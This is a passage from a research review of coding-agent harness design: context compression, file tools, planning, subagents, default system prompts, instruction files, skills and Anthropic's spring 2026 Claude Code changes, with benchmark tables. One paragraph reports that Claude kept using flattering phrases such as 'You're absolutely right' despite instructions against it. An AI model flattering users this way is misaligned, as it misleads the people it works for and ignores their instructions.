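| SWE-bench Pro (316 tasks) | 49,152 | 31 | 72 |
| | 262,144 | 101 | 99 |
| FeatureBench (183 tasks) | 47,104 | 2 | 3 |
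| | 262,144 | 5 | 5 |

In the smallest window, 34 tasks passed only with trimming and 5 only without it, a difference far larger than chance would likely produce. Three other models also solved more of the same tasks with trimming, including Mistral's Devstral, which went from 22 to 53. When the window has ample room, the advantage disappears on the first two benchmarks. On FeatureBench, the average share of target tests fixed was still higher with trimming (30.7% versus 23.9%), but the two configurations came from different versions of the harness, so the cause is uncertain.

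With full history, shrinking the context window from 262,144 tokens to 20,480 reduced the number of solved tasks by 59. Trimming the history recovered 29 of those 59.

Besides trimming the context, the second configuration in Lewis's experiment warns the model when it repeats itself and corrects a few predictable command errors, so the experiment isn't strictly an ablation. Nobody has separated these effects. The baseline harness stops when the context window fills. The trimmed runs took about twice as many turns in total, so much of the gain probably came from being able to keep working.

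Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, found evidence for that explanation. They used one purpose-built harness and changed its parts separately, testing it with Mistral-Medium-3.5 and three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30B, 120B and 550B). They compared four kinds of context management with none at all, at four context window sizes.

| Window (tokens) | Average gain on SWE-bench Verified (points) | Average gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (points) |
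|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64,000 | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96,000 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 128,000 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Without context management, 78.7% of SWE-bench runs overflowed the smallest context window and 8.7% overflowed the largest. No runs overflowed with it. The gain from context management shrinks along with the overflow rate, as we would expect if it mainly stops overflow from ending runs. Fan and colleagues also found that agents went through much the same stages of work at the same points in a run whether or not the harness shortened the history, but they got further when it did.

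A small context window can make a stronger model score lower than a weaker one. At 32,000 tokens with no context management, the 550B Nemotron solved 6.4% of the SWE-bench tasks and the 30B solved 9.4%. With context management, the 550B solved between 51% and 58%. The 550B tends to work for longer than the 30B, so stopping early probably hurt it more.

Fan and colleagues' harness could save copies of the old tool results it removed and give the model a tool for retrieving them, but this made almost no difference. In more than half of the settings with this tool, the model never used it. Compared with removing old results without saving them, adding the tool improved the score in 15 comparisons, worsened it in 14 and left it unchanged in three. The model can reopen a file if it needs to, so the saved copy is mostly redundant.

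The length of a task matters as much as the size of the context window. In *CliffCompaction*, Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) shortened the history with simple rules, such as deleting any older tool result longer than 500 characters. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2.6 solved 73.9% of tasks with its full window and 71.9% when the history was limited to 16,000 tokens. These runs are short enough that the model can do without most of the old text.

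Their test on writing fast GPU programs was very different. When the harness didn't compress the history, 98% of Kimi K2.7's runs filled a 256,000-token window before reaching the 200-step limit, and the resulting programs ran 1.30 times as fast as the standard version. With compression, the agent could continue and its programs ran 2.23 times as fast.

Shortening the history can also increase costs. Dropping the oldest turn at every step changes the beginning of the prompt each time, so the provider can't reuse its earlier computation. With a 16,000-token limit, this method cost 7% to 9% more than sending the full history. Nguyen and colleagues' rules, which change the history only when it reaches the limit, saved 21% to 23%.

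### Why compression can lower the score

Hu and colleagues built a harness called NanoHarness by adding parts to mini-SWE-agent, then tested each part separately on all 200 ProgramBench tasks, where the agent has to recreate a finished program. Context compression lowered the average score by 4.9 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 3.9 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The main difference from Lewis's experiment is that these agents had little to gain from extra room. Hu and colleagues set their limit at 350,000 tokens. Dividing the tokens sent by the number of steps gives an average prompt of about 38,000 tokens for Qwen and 71,000 for DeepSeek without compression. If a conversation grows steadily, its final prompt is about twice the average, which is still far below the limit. Most runs were therefore in no danger of overflowing, and compression could only take information away. (The module also moves long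 tool outputs into files and shows the model a short preview, which can happen well before the limit.)

Agents with compression also stopped sooner, after 41% fewer steps with Qwen and 62% fewer with DeepSeek. The shorter runs account for most of the tokens they saved. Hu and colleagues think the agents lost requirements and debugging details that they needed later.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent could continue a task from a compressed history. They took tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, interrupted a successful run partway through, and had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. A fresh agent then continued with only as many steps as the original run had left. On the software tasks, they also had an agent continue without any history, from either the partly edited repository or the untouched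 one.

| Point of interruption | Untouched repository, no history | Edited repository, no history | Edited repository and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the run | 48.5% solved | 66.7% solved | 64.0% solved |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

Late in a bug fix, much of the progress is saved in the repository, so compressing the conversation doesn't remove it. In web research, the evidence is mostly in the conversation, and success after compression fell from 52.9% at the first interruption point to 34.6% at the last. In ProgramBench, the code is saved, but what the agent learned by running the original program may exist only in the conversation until the agent writes code that uses it.

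Agents failed in two ways. When the summary left out information, they repeated earlier work until they ran out of steps. When a guess appeared in the summary as fact, they tended to stop too early. The second kind of failure would fit Hu and colleagues' shorter runs, though nobody has checked those runs for it. Some of the failures in Chen and colleagues' runs may also come from the strict step limit, which left agents too few steps to recover from an unlucky wrong turn.

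How the harness compresses text also matters. On Terminal-Bench with a 16,000-token limit, Kimi K2.6 scored 61.4% when the harness used Nguyen and colleagues' rules and 55.5% when it used summaries written by the model. The researchers argue that the model has no reason to go back and check the files when a summary is mostly correct, but does when the text has obvious gaps.

A model can also learn when to compress its context. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains a model to request compression when it finishes a stage of the work. The trained model's pass rate fell when the researchers ignored these requests, so the compression itself was helping. But this model had been trained to work from a summary after each request, and an untrained model's pass rate might not fall without compression.

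### Tools beyond the command line

An agent can read, search and edit files with only a command line, so special tools for those jobs are convenient but not necessary. How much they help depends on how well the model manages without them. Fan and colleagues tested this by removing seven tools and leaving only the command line. They also removed the planning part, described below. All these runs used a 128,000-token context window.

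| SWE-bench Verified: pass rate (cost per task) | Full harness | Command line only | No planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 10.2% ($0.03) | 13.6% ($0.02) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 42.4% ($0.35) | 46.6% ($0.25) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 69.4% ($1.11) | 67.8% ($3.31) |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 45.4% ($1.72) | 69.0% ($4.65) |

The smallest Nemotron kept calling tools that no longer existed. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its command-line runs ended after such a call. Yao and colleagues saw the same fault in a small Qwen model in Goose. The largest Nemotron did better without the tools, at less than half the cost, because it combined several operations in one command.

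A developer can't predict from a model's overall ability whether it needs file tools. Mistral was the best model on SWE-bench with the full harness, but it lost 23 points with only the command line, and about a third of those command-line runs ended before it had edited a file. On Terminal-Bench, it scored 7 points higher with only the command line. With the full harness, it had already been doing 72% of its work there through the command line, compared with 40% on SWE-bench. A few dozen logged runs would show a developer which tools a model uses.

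The file tools removed in this ablation also required the model to read a file before changing it and checked Python code for errors after each edit. Losing those checks could account for some of Mistral's drop in performance.

Hu and colleagues got a different result with two strong models. Adding four file tools to a command-line harness raised ProgramBench scores by 4.6 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The tools may have helped because building a whole program means creating and revising many files, but the experiment doesn't isolate the reason. Neither study reports repeated runs of each setting, but Hu and colleagues saw a gain with both models, which makes the direction of the effect more believable.

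### Planning

In Fan and colleagues' harness, planning means the model writes a task list, updates it with a tool, and sees the current version at every step. For the 30B Nemotron, this nearly doubled the SWE-bench pass rate, and it seems to have kept the model from stopping too early. Without a plan, half of its runs ended within five turns, and 69% of them ended without any edit. With a plan, the median run lasted 40 turns, and 28% ended without an edit.

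The two strongest models didn't have that problem. Planning changed their pass rates by 2.0 points or less, which could easily be chance, but lowered their costs by about 30%, mostly because they did less checking after the edit. The 550B model's median run fell from 108 turns to 74. The extra checks evidently found few errors on this benchmark, though a team with less thorough tests might want to keep them.

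The saving may not carry over to other work or other ways of planning. When Hu and colleagues added a to-do list on ProgramBench, both models improved slightly and took about as many steps as before, but Qwen3.7-Max used 21% more input tokens and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 4% more.

### Subagents with a specific job

A subagent is a second run of the model that starts with an empty conversation, does one piece of the work and reports back. Hu and colleagues tried a general set of subagents and a task-specific set. The general set followed the usual stages of software development (requirements, architecture, coding, testing and repair) and lowered both models' scores. In the task-specific set, subagents studied how the original program behaved, compared the new program with the original, and reviewed the result before submission. This raised scores by 5.9 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 4.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro,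 more than any other single part of the harness.

Both sets made the agents busier, so activity alone doesn't explain the gain. In mini-SWE-agent, the models often ran the original program far too many times or hardly at all before writing their own, and the task-specific subagents corrected this. For a copy of the data-processing tool jq, the agent made 133 trial runs in mini-SWE-agent and passed 25% of the tests. In the full NanoHarness, it made 43 and passed 68%. For the calendar program calcurse, the trial runs rose instead, from 3 to 45, and the share of tests passed went from 62% to 75%.

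The benefit may come mostly from telling an agent to compare its program with the original, rather than from splitting the work among agents. That is good advice for every ProgramBench task, and a sentence in the main prompt might have achieved much of the same effect, but Hu and colleagues didn't test such a prompt. The advice is useless for most other coding work, where there is no finished program to compare with.

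With every part switched on, NanoHarness scored 7.4 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Qwen and 6.2 points higher with DeepSeek, and came within about 2 points of OpenCode and Claude Code. The separate gains from the tools and the task-specific subagents add up to more than this, 10.5 points with Qwen and 8.0 with DeepSeek. Either these two parts overlap, or the compression and general subagents lowered the full version's score. Removing each part from the full version would have helped to show which, but Hu and colleagues only added parts to the bare version.

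### What the model lacks and what it already does

Space in the context window is the only thing here that no model, however capable, can provide for itself. Even a model that knows when to compress its context needs a harness to carry out the request. The other useful parts make up for weaknesses of particular models. File tools help models that use the command line poorly, and a plan helps models that give up early. ProgramBench's task-specific subagents supplied a method that two strong models often failed to follow unprompted. The tool for retrieving old results and the general subagents mostly duplicated what the models could already do, and the general subagents also did harm.

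Weaknesses of this kind can disappear with the next model. An engineer at Anthropic describes building web applications with a harness in which one agent wrote the specification, one wrote the code and one tested the result. The engineer writes that every part of the harness "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, so an earlier version of the harness regularly cleared the conversation and started a new agent with a handover note. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer dropped the restarts. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into one-feature stages, and the model still built coherently for over two hours.

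The engineer kept the testing agent in a smaller role. It was no longer needed for features that Opus 4.6 could build reliably, but in a music program it still found an audio recording button that recorded nothing. The engineer had first tried removing many parts of the harness at once, which made the results worse and left it unclear which part mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better, though this is a developer's judgement of a few applications rather than a scored test. The model also changed while parts were being removed, so nobody knows whether Opus 4.5 could have managed without the stages too.

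## Experiments that change only the instructions

Anyone can change an agent's instructions without writing code. In most tests so far, changing them strongly affects how the agent works but has little effect on how many tasks it solves. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) cites an early sign of this from a program that automatically rewrote every part of a harness. The gains came from better tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs between the model's steps), not from the new system prompt alone.

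### What developers put in default prompts

*How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior*, a February 2026 post Breunig wrote with the software firm nilenso, compares the default prompts of six coding agents. Breunig finds that the prompts differ because developers use them to correct a particular model's habits and to shape what the product is like to use.

Some corrections are very common. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cursor all tell their models to write few code comments. Several developers also press the model to make independent tool calls at the same time, and Breunig attributes the need for this instruction to training examples that do one thing after another. A more specific correction is OpenAI's instruction that Codex needn't ask users to save a file, because Codex and the user work on the same computer. nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts* suggests that the model still behaves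 as if it were in a chat window, where users have to copy the code out. This is a plausible guess based on the prompt's wording.

The developers disagree on matters of taste. OpenAI told Codex not to add tests to a project that has none, while Google tells Gemini CLI to add tests with every feature or bug fix. They also disagree about autonomy, according to nilenso's *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy*. OpenAI told GPT-5.2 to keep going until it had solved the problem, and to make changes rather than propose them. Anthropic gives Claude a tool for asking the user questions and encourages the model to use it. Gemini CLI tells the model to check before going beyond the request when a user is present, and to avoid asking anything when there isn't one. An unattended benchmark run of Gemini CLI therefore can't show how often it would check with a person.

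Barbaste and colleagues read the July 2026 source code of 11 harnesses, using a circulated copy for Claude Code. The table shows some of the rules they found.

| Default prompt, July 2026 | Length of answers | Changes nobody asked for | Git commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Short, with no word limit in the public version | Forbidden | Only if the user asks |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | Concise | No fixes to unrelated bugs | Forbidden |
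| Codex with GPT-5.6 | Covered in a section on personality | No rule | No rule |
| OpenCode | Under four lines in the general prompt, no number in the one for Claude | No unnecessary new files | Only if the user asks |
| Mistral Vibe | Under 150 words for most tasks | As few changes as possible | Instructions on how to commit |
| OpenHands | No general rule | No duplicate versions of a file | Instructions on how to commit |

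Some of these rules are recent. In April, Mistral still forbade its agent to commit code. Barbaste and colleagues think developers drop such rules once their models have learned them in training. That may be true of Codex, but they didn't run any models to test this, and developers might also drop a rule because users dislike it.

Published prompt lengths disagree because people count different things. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) compared prompts from February 2026 and counted 1,490 lines for Claude Code (version 2.1.50), 298 for Codex and 245 for Gemini CLI. In Breunig's comparison from the same month, Claude Code's prompt is less than half as long as either of the other two. Mason's count for Claude Code includes the definitions of more than 15 tools, which probably explains most of the contradiction. Pi's entire prompt was only 30 or 40 lines long in July 2026.

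Other harnesses besides Codex also change their prompt with the model. OpenCode has nine base prompts and chooses one by the model's name. The harness Hermes sends extra rules about using tools to GPT, Gemini and several other families but never to Claude. In code comments, its developers cite failures they saw in particular models.

Claude Code has other rules, besides those on commits, that remain when its system prompt is removed. In the version Mason examined, the rule to read a file before editing it appeared three times, twice in tool definitions. The instructions also told the model always to use its to-do list, but the part on commits told it never to. A harness doesn't always enforce its written rules. According to OpenCode's description of its editing tool, an edit will fail if the model hasn't read the file, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that checks this. Claude Code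 does check, which is why it rejected Fable 5's correct first version in the security task.

### One model under two developers' prompts

Breunig and nilenso also tested the effect of default prompts by giving Claude Opus 4.5 tasks from SWE-bench Pro with either Claude Code's system prompt or Codex's. With Codex's prompt, the model read the documentation and code first and then implemented the fix once. With Claude Code's prompt, it tried something, saw what broke and repaired it. Every run solved its task.

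The post doesn't give the number of tasks or runs, and nobody reran the model with the same prompt for comparison. Two runs with the same setup can take different routes, as Bjarnason and colleagues' Django example showed. But Breunig reports the same contrast across many tasks, which is unlikely to be only luck. The post also doesn't make clear whether the model ran in OpenCode or Claude Code, so we don't know which tools and tool descriptions it had.

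Breunig concludes that the model sets the limit on an agent's performance and the system prompt determines whether the agent reaches it. The experiment is evidence about how the model worked, but it doesn't support the claim about the prompt, because both prompts led to a solution every time.

A developer who had used both companies' models in Pi disagreed that prompts are the main cause of the difference between Claude Code and Codex. Pi gives every model the same short prompt by default, yet the developer still saw a clear difference in autonomy and attributed it to reinforcement learning in post-training. This is an impression from everyday use, not a measurement, but OpenAI's prompts also support it. nilenso found that the prompt for GPT-5.2-Codex was half as long as GPT-5.2's and lacked its rules about autonomy, even though OpenAI describes GPT-5.2-Codex as made for long-running tasks.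 The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had trained the behaviour into the model.

The two observations are compatible because they concern different habits. Breunig's swap changed how the model investigated and edited, while the reply was about how long a model works before returning to the user. The prompt could control how a model investigates and edits, while training controls how long it works.

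To find out, someone would have to run both models under both prompts, in one harness with the same tools, and repeat each combination several times. They could then count something specific, such as how often the agent asks a question when the request is vague. **The numbers in this example are invented.**

| Vague requests on which the agent asks a question (%) | Claude Code's prompt | Codex's prompt |
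|---|---|---|
| Claude | 40 | 30 |
| GPT | 15 | 5 |

The products as shipped are 35 points apart (40 against 5). Changing the prompt moves either model by 10 points, and changing the model moves the result by 25 under either prompt, so 25 of the 35 points come from the model and 10 from the prompt. Real results might not add up this neatly, because a developer may have trained its model with its own prompt, which could make the model respond unusually strongly to that prompt. A third column with a short, neutral prompt like Pi's would show what each model does without a rule.

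### Whether an agent leaves correct code alone

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence that wording can change an agent's habit. The researchers took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applied the correct fix to each before giving the agent the original bug report. The agent should have left the code alone, though it could edit tests and documentation without penalty. They tested Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 mini in Codex, using four versions of the request.

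| Code correctly left alone (% of tasks) | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| Edit the codebase to address the report | 56.5 | 36.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5 | 47.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 80.5 | 88.5 |

The wording of the request changed GPT-5.4 mini's score by 52 points and Sonnet 4.6's by 24, each with a margin of error of about 4 to 7 points. It also changed which model looked better. Sonnet led by 20 points when the request asked for an edit but trailed by 8 when the request allowed the agent to do nothing. Giving two models the same instruction can therefore make them more or less alike, depending on the instruction.

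The third row shows that an agent can follow an instruction without producing the result the instruction was meant to achieve. Given only the bug report, Sonnet tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 42.5% of runs. When told to reproduce it first, Sonnet did so in 70% and more often recognised that the bug was already fixed, but it edited the code about as often as before. It edited less often only when the request made clear that changing nothing was acceptable. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest didn't have the same effect. The share of code left alone rose from 61.5% to 65.8%, which could be chance.

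The most successful instruction also made the agents more likely to leave real bugs unfixed. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared another 150 cases in which an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug, so the agent needed to change the code. Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of these cases when given only the bug report, and in 81.3% when told that it could leave the code unchanged. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. Even without the instruction, both models left a faulty fix alone more often than a correct one. The instruction made them more reluctant to edit without making them better at telling a good fix from a bad one.

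On ordinary bugs that nobody had fixed, none of the four wordings clearly changed the pass rate. Sonnet's stayed between 70.0% and 72.5%. A team that measured only pass rates would have concluded that the wording didn't matter. The experiment added sentences only to the request, and the same sentences might have a different effect in a system prompt.

### More detail and less detail

*An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) tests whether more detailed instructions help more, using five system prompts that each add a rule to the one before. It combines these with four small open-weight models, two programming languages, three ways of giving examples and three ways of sampling and scoring answers, for 360 configurations.

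The effect of adding rules to the prompt depended on the model, the programming language and whether the prompt included examples. When GPT-OSS-20B wrote Java with no examples, its pass rate was between 38% and 42% with all five prompts, and the differences could be chance. With three fixed examples, its pass rate fell to 14% with the shortest prompt and 30% with the longest, so the extra rules made up for part of the harm done by the examples. In Python, the same changes made no clear difference. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, wrote worse Java when the prompt had more rules. These models wrote single functions without tools, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a modern agent would perform, but the experiment shows that a rule that helps in one setup may not help in another.

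Removing instructions doesn't necessarily change behaviour much either. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and let it control a body on a simulated island for 30 hours with no assigned task. Thirteen agents had a file describing them as curious and easily bored. Five more had no such file and a reduced system prompt, but the range of things they did was not clearly different. The agents' interest in exploring therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from the instruction to be curious. However, a comparison with only five agents could easily miss a moderate effect, and the result may not apply to coding tasks such as fixing a repository, which are very different from stacking blocks on an island.

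### Instruction files in repositories

CLAUDE.md and its counterpart for other harnesses, AGENTS.md, are now common. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one of them in 26% of popular, active repositories (6,006 of 22,854).

Harnesses present these files to the model as orders. Claude Code introduces CLAUDE.md with a note that its contents override any default behaviour and that the model must follow them exactly, according to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026). The model sees the code only later, as the output of a tool. This matters when a file is out of date. A line such as "Use print() for progress messages" is worded as a command but describes the code as it was when someone wrote the line. If the project has since moved to a logging library, the agent may follow the old line rather than the current code.

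Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether instruction files help coding agents, using four models in three harnesses. They collected 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written an instruction file, and ran each task with that file, with no file and with one the agent had generated. They also tested generated files on 300 older SWE-bench tasks.

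The developers' files raised the pass rate by 2.4 points on average, which could be chance (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered it by 0.5 points on the SWE-bench tasks and 2 points on the others, which could also be chance. They raised costs by 20% and 23% respectively. The pass rate was higher with the developers' files than with the generated ones (p = 0.038), so a team that wants such a file has some reason to write it by hand.

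The files changed how the agents worked. Agents used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. All four models also ran more tests and searched more of the repository when they had a file. Most files included an overview of the repository, but agents with an overview took no fewer steps to reach the code they needed to change. GPT-5.1 mini took longer because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, even though the harness had already put the text in its context.

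In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) repeated the comparison with Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.5. The agents had no context file, the full file in the prompt, or a set of topic pages to read when needed. Khatri ran each task three times under each condition.

| Pass rate (%) | No file | Full file | Pages on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 15 tasks | 53.3 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
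| Codex, 17 tasks | 58.8 | 56.9 | 52.9 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out useful gains. Khatri calculates that it would detect a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time. The near misses are more informative. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, it built the right optimisation but introduced a bug. An instruction file about the repository wouldn't have prevented either mistake.

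One instruction file does seem to have changed how Claude worked. The file, from the compiler project opshin, warns agents that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the warning, 2.4 times with the full file, and 1.7 times with pages it could read on demand. Codex took about the same time with or without the file. The Claude result comes from four tasks and could be chance (p = 0.25), but fewer full runs are what the warning was meant to produce.

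Khatri reports that an earlier experiment, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), found shorter running times and fewer output tokens with an instruction file, while Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs. The results may differ because agents do what the file asks. A warning about slow tests would then save money and a request for thorough testing would cost money, so the average effect of having a file would depend on which files the researchers chose.

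### Skills and other packaged workflows

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference material, that an agent loads when needed. In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 98 public skills for software work. They wrote ten tasks for each skill and ran every task with and without the skill, using GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.6 in Codex, and Kimi K2.6 and Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code.

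The agents passed 76.6% of the checks without the skills and 76.9% with them. Four of the 98 skills helped significantly and two did significant harm. Chance alone would produce about that many significant results, since a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag up to about five of 98 skills that had no effect. But at least one benefit is probably real: a skill for the configuration library Viper raised the score by 17.7 points and helped in all four combinations of model and harness. Without it, half the runs never used the expected library. The worst skill, on asynchronous Python code, lowered the score by 17.0 points. In some runs with that skill, the agent followed the skill's template instead of the task, for example by putting files in the wrong place.

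Han and colleagues conclude that a skill's value depends on the model and harness. One of their reasons is that 40 of the 98 skills helped Kimi K2.6 in one harness and hurt it in the other. But this count is no evidence that a skill's effect depends on the harness, because if none of the skills had any effect, roughly half would still show opposite signs by chance.

Claims that skills do harm have the same problem. In another test, SkillsBench, skills chosen by experts raised the pass rate by 16.6 points on average but seemed to lower it on some tasks. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed 7,554 of its runs and found that none of those losses was statistically significant after they corrected for testing many tasks. They also found four tasks whose skill folders held only placeholders, and a harness that added 48 skills of its own in most runs.

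The large average gain in SkillsBench may be consistent with the 0.3 points that Han and colleagues found. SkillsBench used skills that experts supplied for particular tasks in eight fields, most of them outside software. Han and colleagues used public skills for ordinary programming, where a model probably already knows much of the material.

Skills can still change how an agent works. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a comparison of trajectories on 49 tasks in which skills changed the agents' behaviour but barely affected the pass rate. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) quotes results from Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code on two skills for test-driven development, in which the agent writes a failing test before the code. With one skill, average token use rose from 83,000 to 148,000 and the agent solved one more task out of 14. With the other,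 token use fell from 374,000 to 236,000 and the agent solved one fewer task out of ten.

A workflow might make different agents more alike by giving each one the habits it lacks. *LH-Bench* (2026) hints at this. It tested Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI on turning designs into working web pages, with and without an expert's written workflow, and graded the work from 1 to 5. The workflow raised Codex's score by 0.87, Claude Code's by 0.15 and Gemini CLI's by 0.05. Without it, Codex hardly ever previewed and corrected its page, while Gemini CLI seems to have done so. The comparison rests on only seven pairs of runs, and each harness ran a different model, so it can't show whether the habit comes from the harness or the model.

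Superpowers is one of the most widely used packages. Anthropic's *Superpowers* page listed just over a million installs in May 2026. The package makes the agent discuss requirements before coding, write tests first, look for the root cause of a bug before fixing it, and hand parts of the work to subagents, with built-in code review. *AI Coding Tool Benchmark* (Tran, 2026) compared Superpowers and seven other add-ons with plain Claude Code in April 2026, using Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. Three language models graded the results out of 200.

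| Average grade (out of 200) | Plain Claude Code | Superpowers |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 121.5 | 123.4 |
| Bug fix | 174.8 | 155.5 |
| Refactoring | 160.3 | 150.8 |

Plain Claude Code came third of the nine setups overall, statistically tied with the first, and Superpowers came last. This is reasonable evidence that add-ons don't automatically improve a strong model's work, but weak evidence against Superpowers itself. On the bug fix, Tran forced the agent to use two of Superpowers' skills but had no such rule for the other setups. The bug-fix grade also comes from just two runs, which the graders scored repeatedly, and on the refactoring task the graders' rankings agreed no better than chance. Because Tran used only one model, we can't tell from the benchmark whether Superpowers would bring Claude and GPT closer together.

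### Habits that resist instructions

Agents most readily follow instructions to take a concrete action at a recognisable moment, such as using uv to install a package or reproducing a bug before editing, but they don't always comply. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked agents' commits in real projects against the projects' instruction files. Compliance was common but varied with the kind of instruction and the agent.

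Habits that can appear in any sentence or line of code are harder to suppress. Anthropic told Claude Code to avoid excessive praise such as "You're absolutely right", but the model kept using such phrases. Anthropic removed that instruction, along with the rest of the section on tone, when it released Opus 4.6, and nilenso attributes the eventual fix to training. Code comments can be hard to suppress for a different reason. Breunig and nilenso saw Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning in comments when its separate thinking mode was off, so a rule against comments in that setting would also remove the place where the model reasons.

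Developers leave some behaviour out of the harness's prompt. None of the 11 prompts that Barbaste and colleagues read tells the model to refuse harmful requests, so replacing one of them wouldn't remove an instruction to refuse. If a coding agent with one of these prompts declines to write malware, the refusal has to come from the model's training or from checks on the provider's servers.

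## What happened when developers changed shipped products

Companies update coding agents for practical reasons, and researchers can study these updates afterwards as natural experiments. The updates involve real work, including habits that benchmarks leave out, such as returning to a session after lunch. But a company often changes several things in one update, and one of them may be the model.

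### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, some Claude Code users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes Anthropic had made to its products. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected.

| Change | In force | Models affected |
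|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted from some sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In its tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the loss of capability. It added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people stayed on medium. Benchmarks of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code's default setup therefore used a lower effort level in late March than in February.

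A bug in Claude Code deleted the model's earlier reasoning. The harness normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic wanted to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break by clearing the old reasoning once. Instead, the harness cleared all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working but gradually lost the record of why it was acting as it was, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the servers from reusing earlier computation, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

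This bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and benchmark runs normally have no such breaks. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

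Anthropic added the word limits for Opus 4.7, which tends to write a lot. The instruction, 22 words of the system prompt, was to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in the final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. After the complaints, Anthropic used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the limits in place, and Anthropic removed them.

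The harm was probably real, since a drop in both models is less likely to be luck than a drop in one. Its size is uncertain. Anthropic doesn't say how many tests it ran or how often it repeated them, and a rerun alone can change a score by a few points. The published figure is probably too high, because it comes from the one test that showed a problem. Anthropic also says that the limits caused the harm in combination with other prompt changes, which it doesn't list.

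The dates help to separate the three causes. The word limits began on 16 April and lasted four days, so they can't explain the complaints from March. None of the three changes was in force between 10 and 16 April. But the limits arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so users who switched models that day couldn't have told the effect of the new prompt from that of the new model. Users who stayed with Opus 4.6 had a fairer comparison, because their model didn't change.

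Anthropic has published a measured effect, 3%, only for the word limits. It says the loss from the effort setting was slight and gives no figure for the deleted reasoning, so the 3% doesn't show that the word limits did the most harm.

### Thirty-five releases with the same model

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* that users often blame the model when an agent gets worse after an update. To measure the effect of harness updates alone, they ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, with the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B on their own server. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for a total of 3,500 runs.

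The later releases did not solve significantly more tasks, and some early ones did better than their successors. But the later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls.

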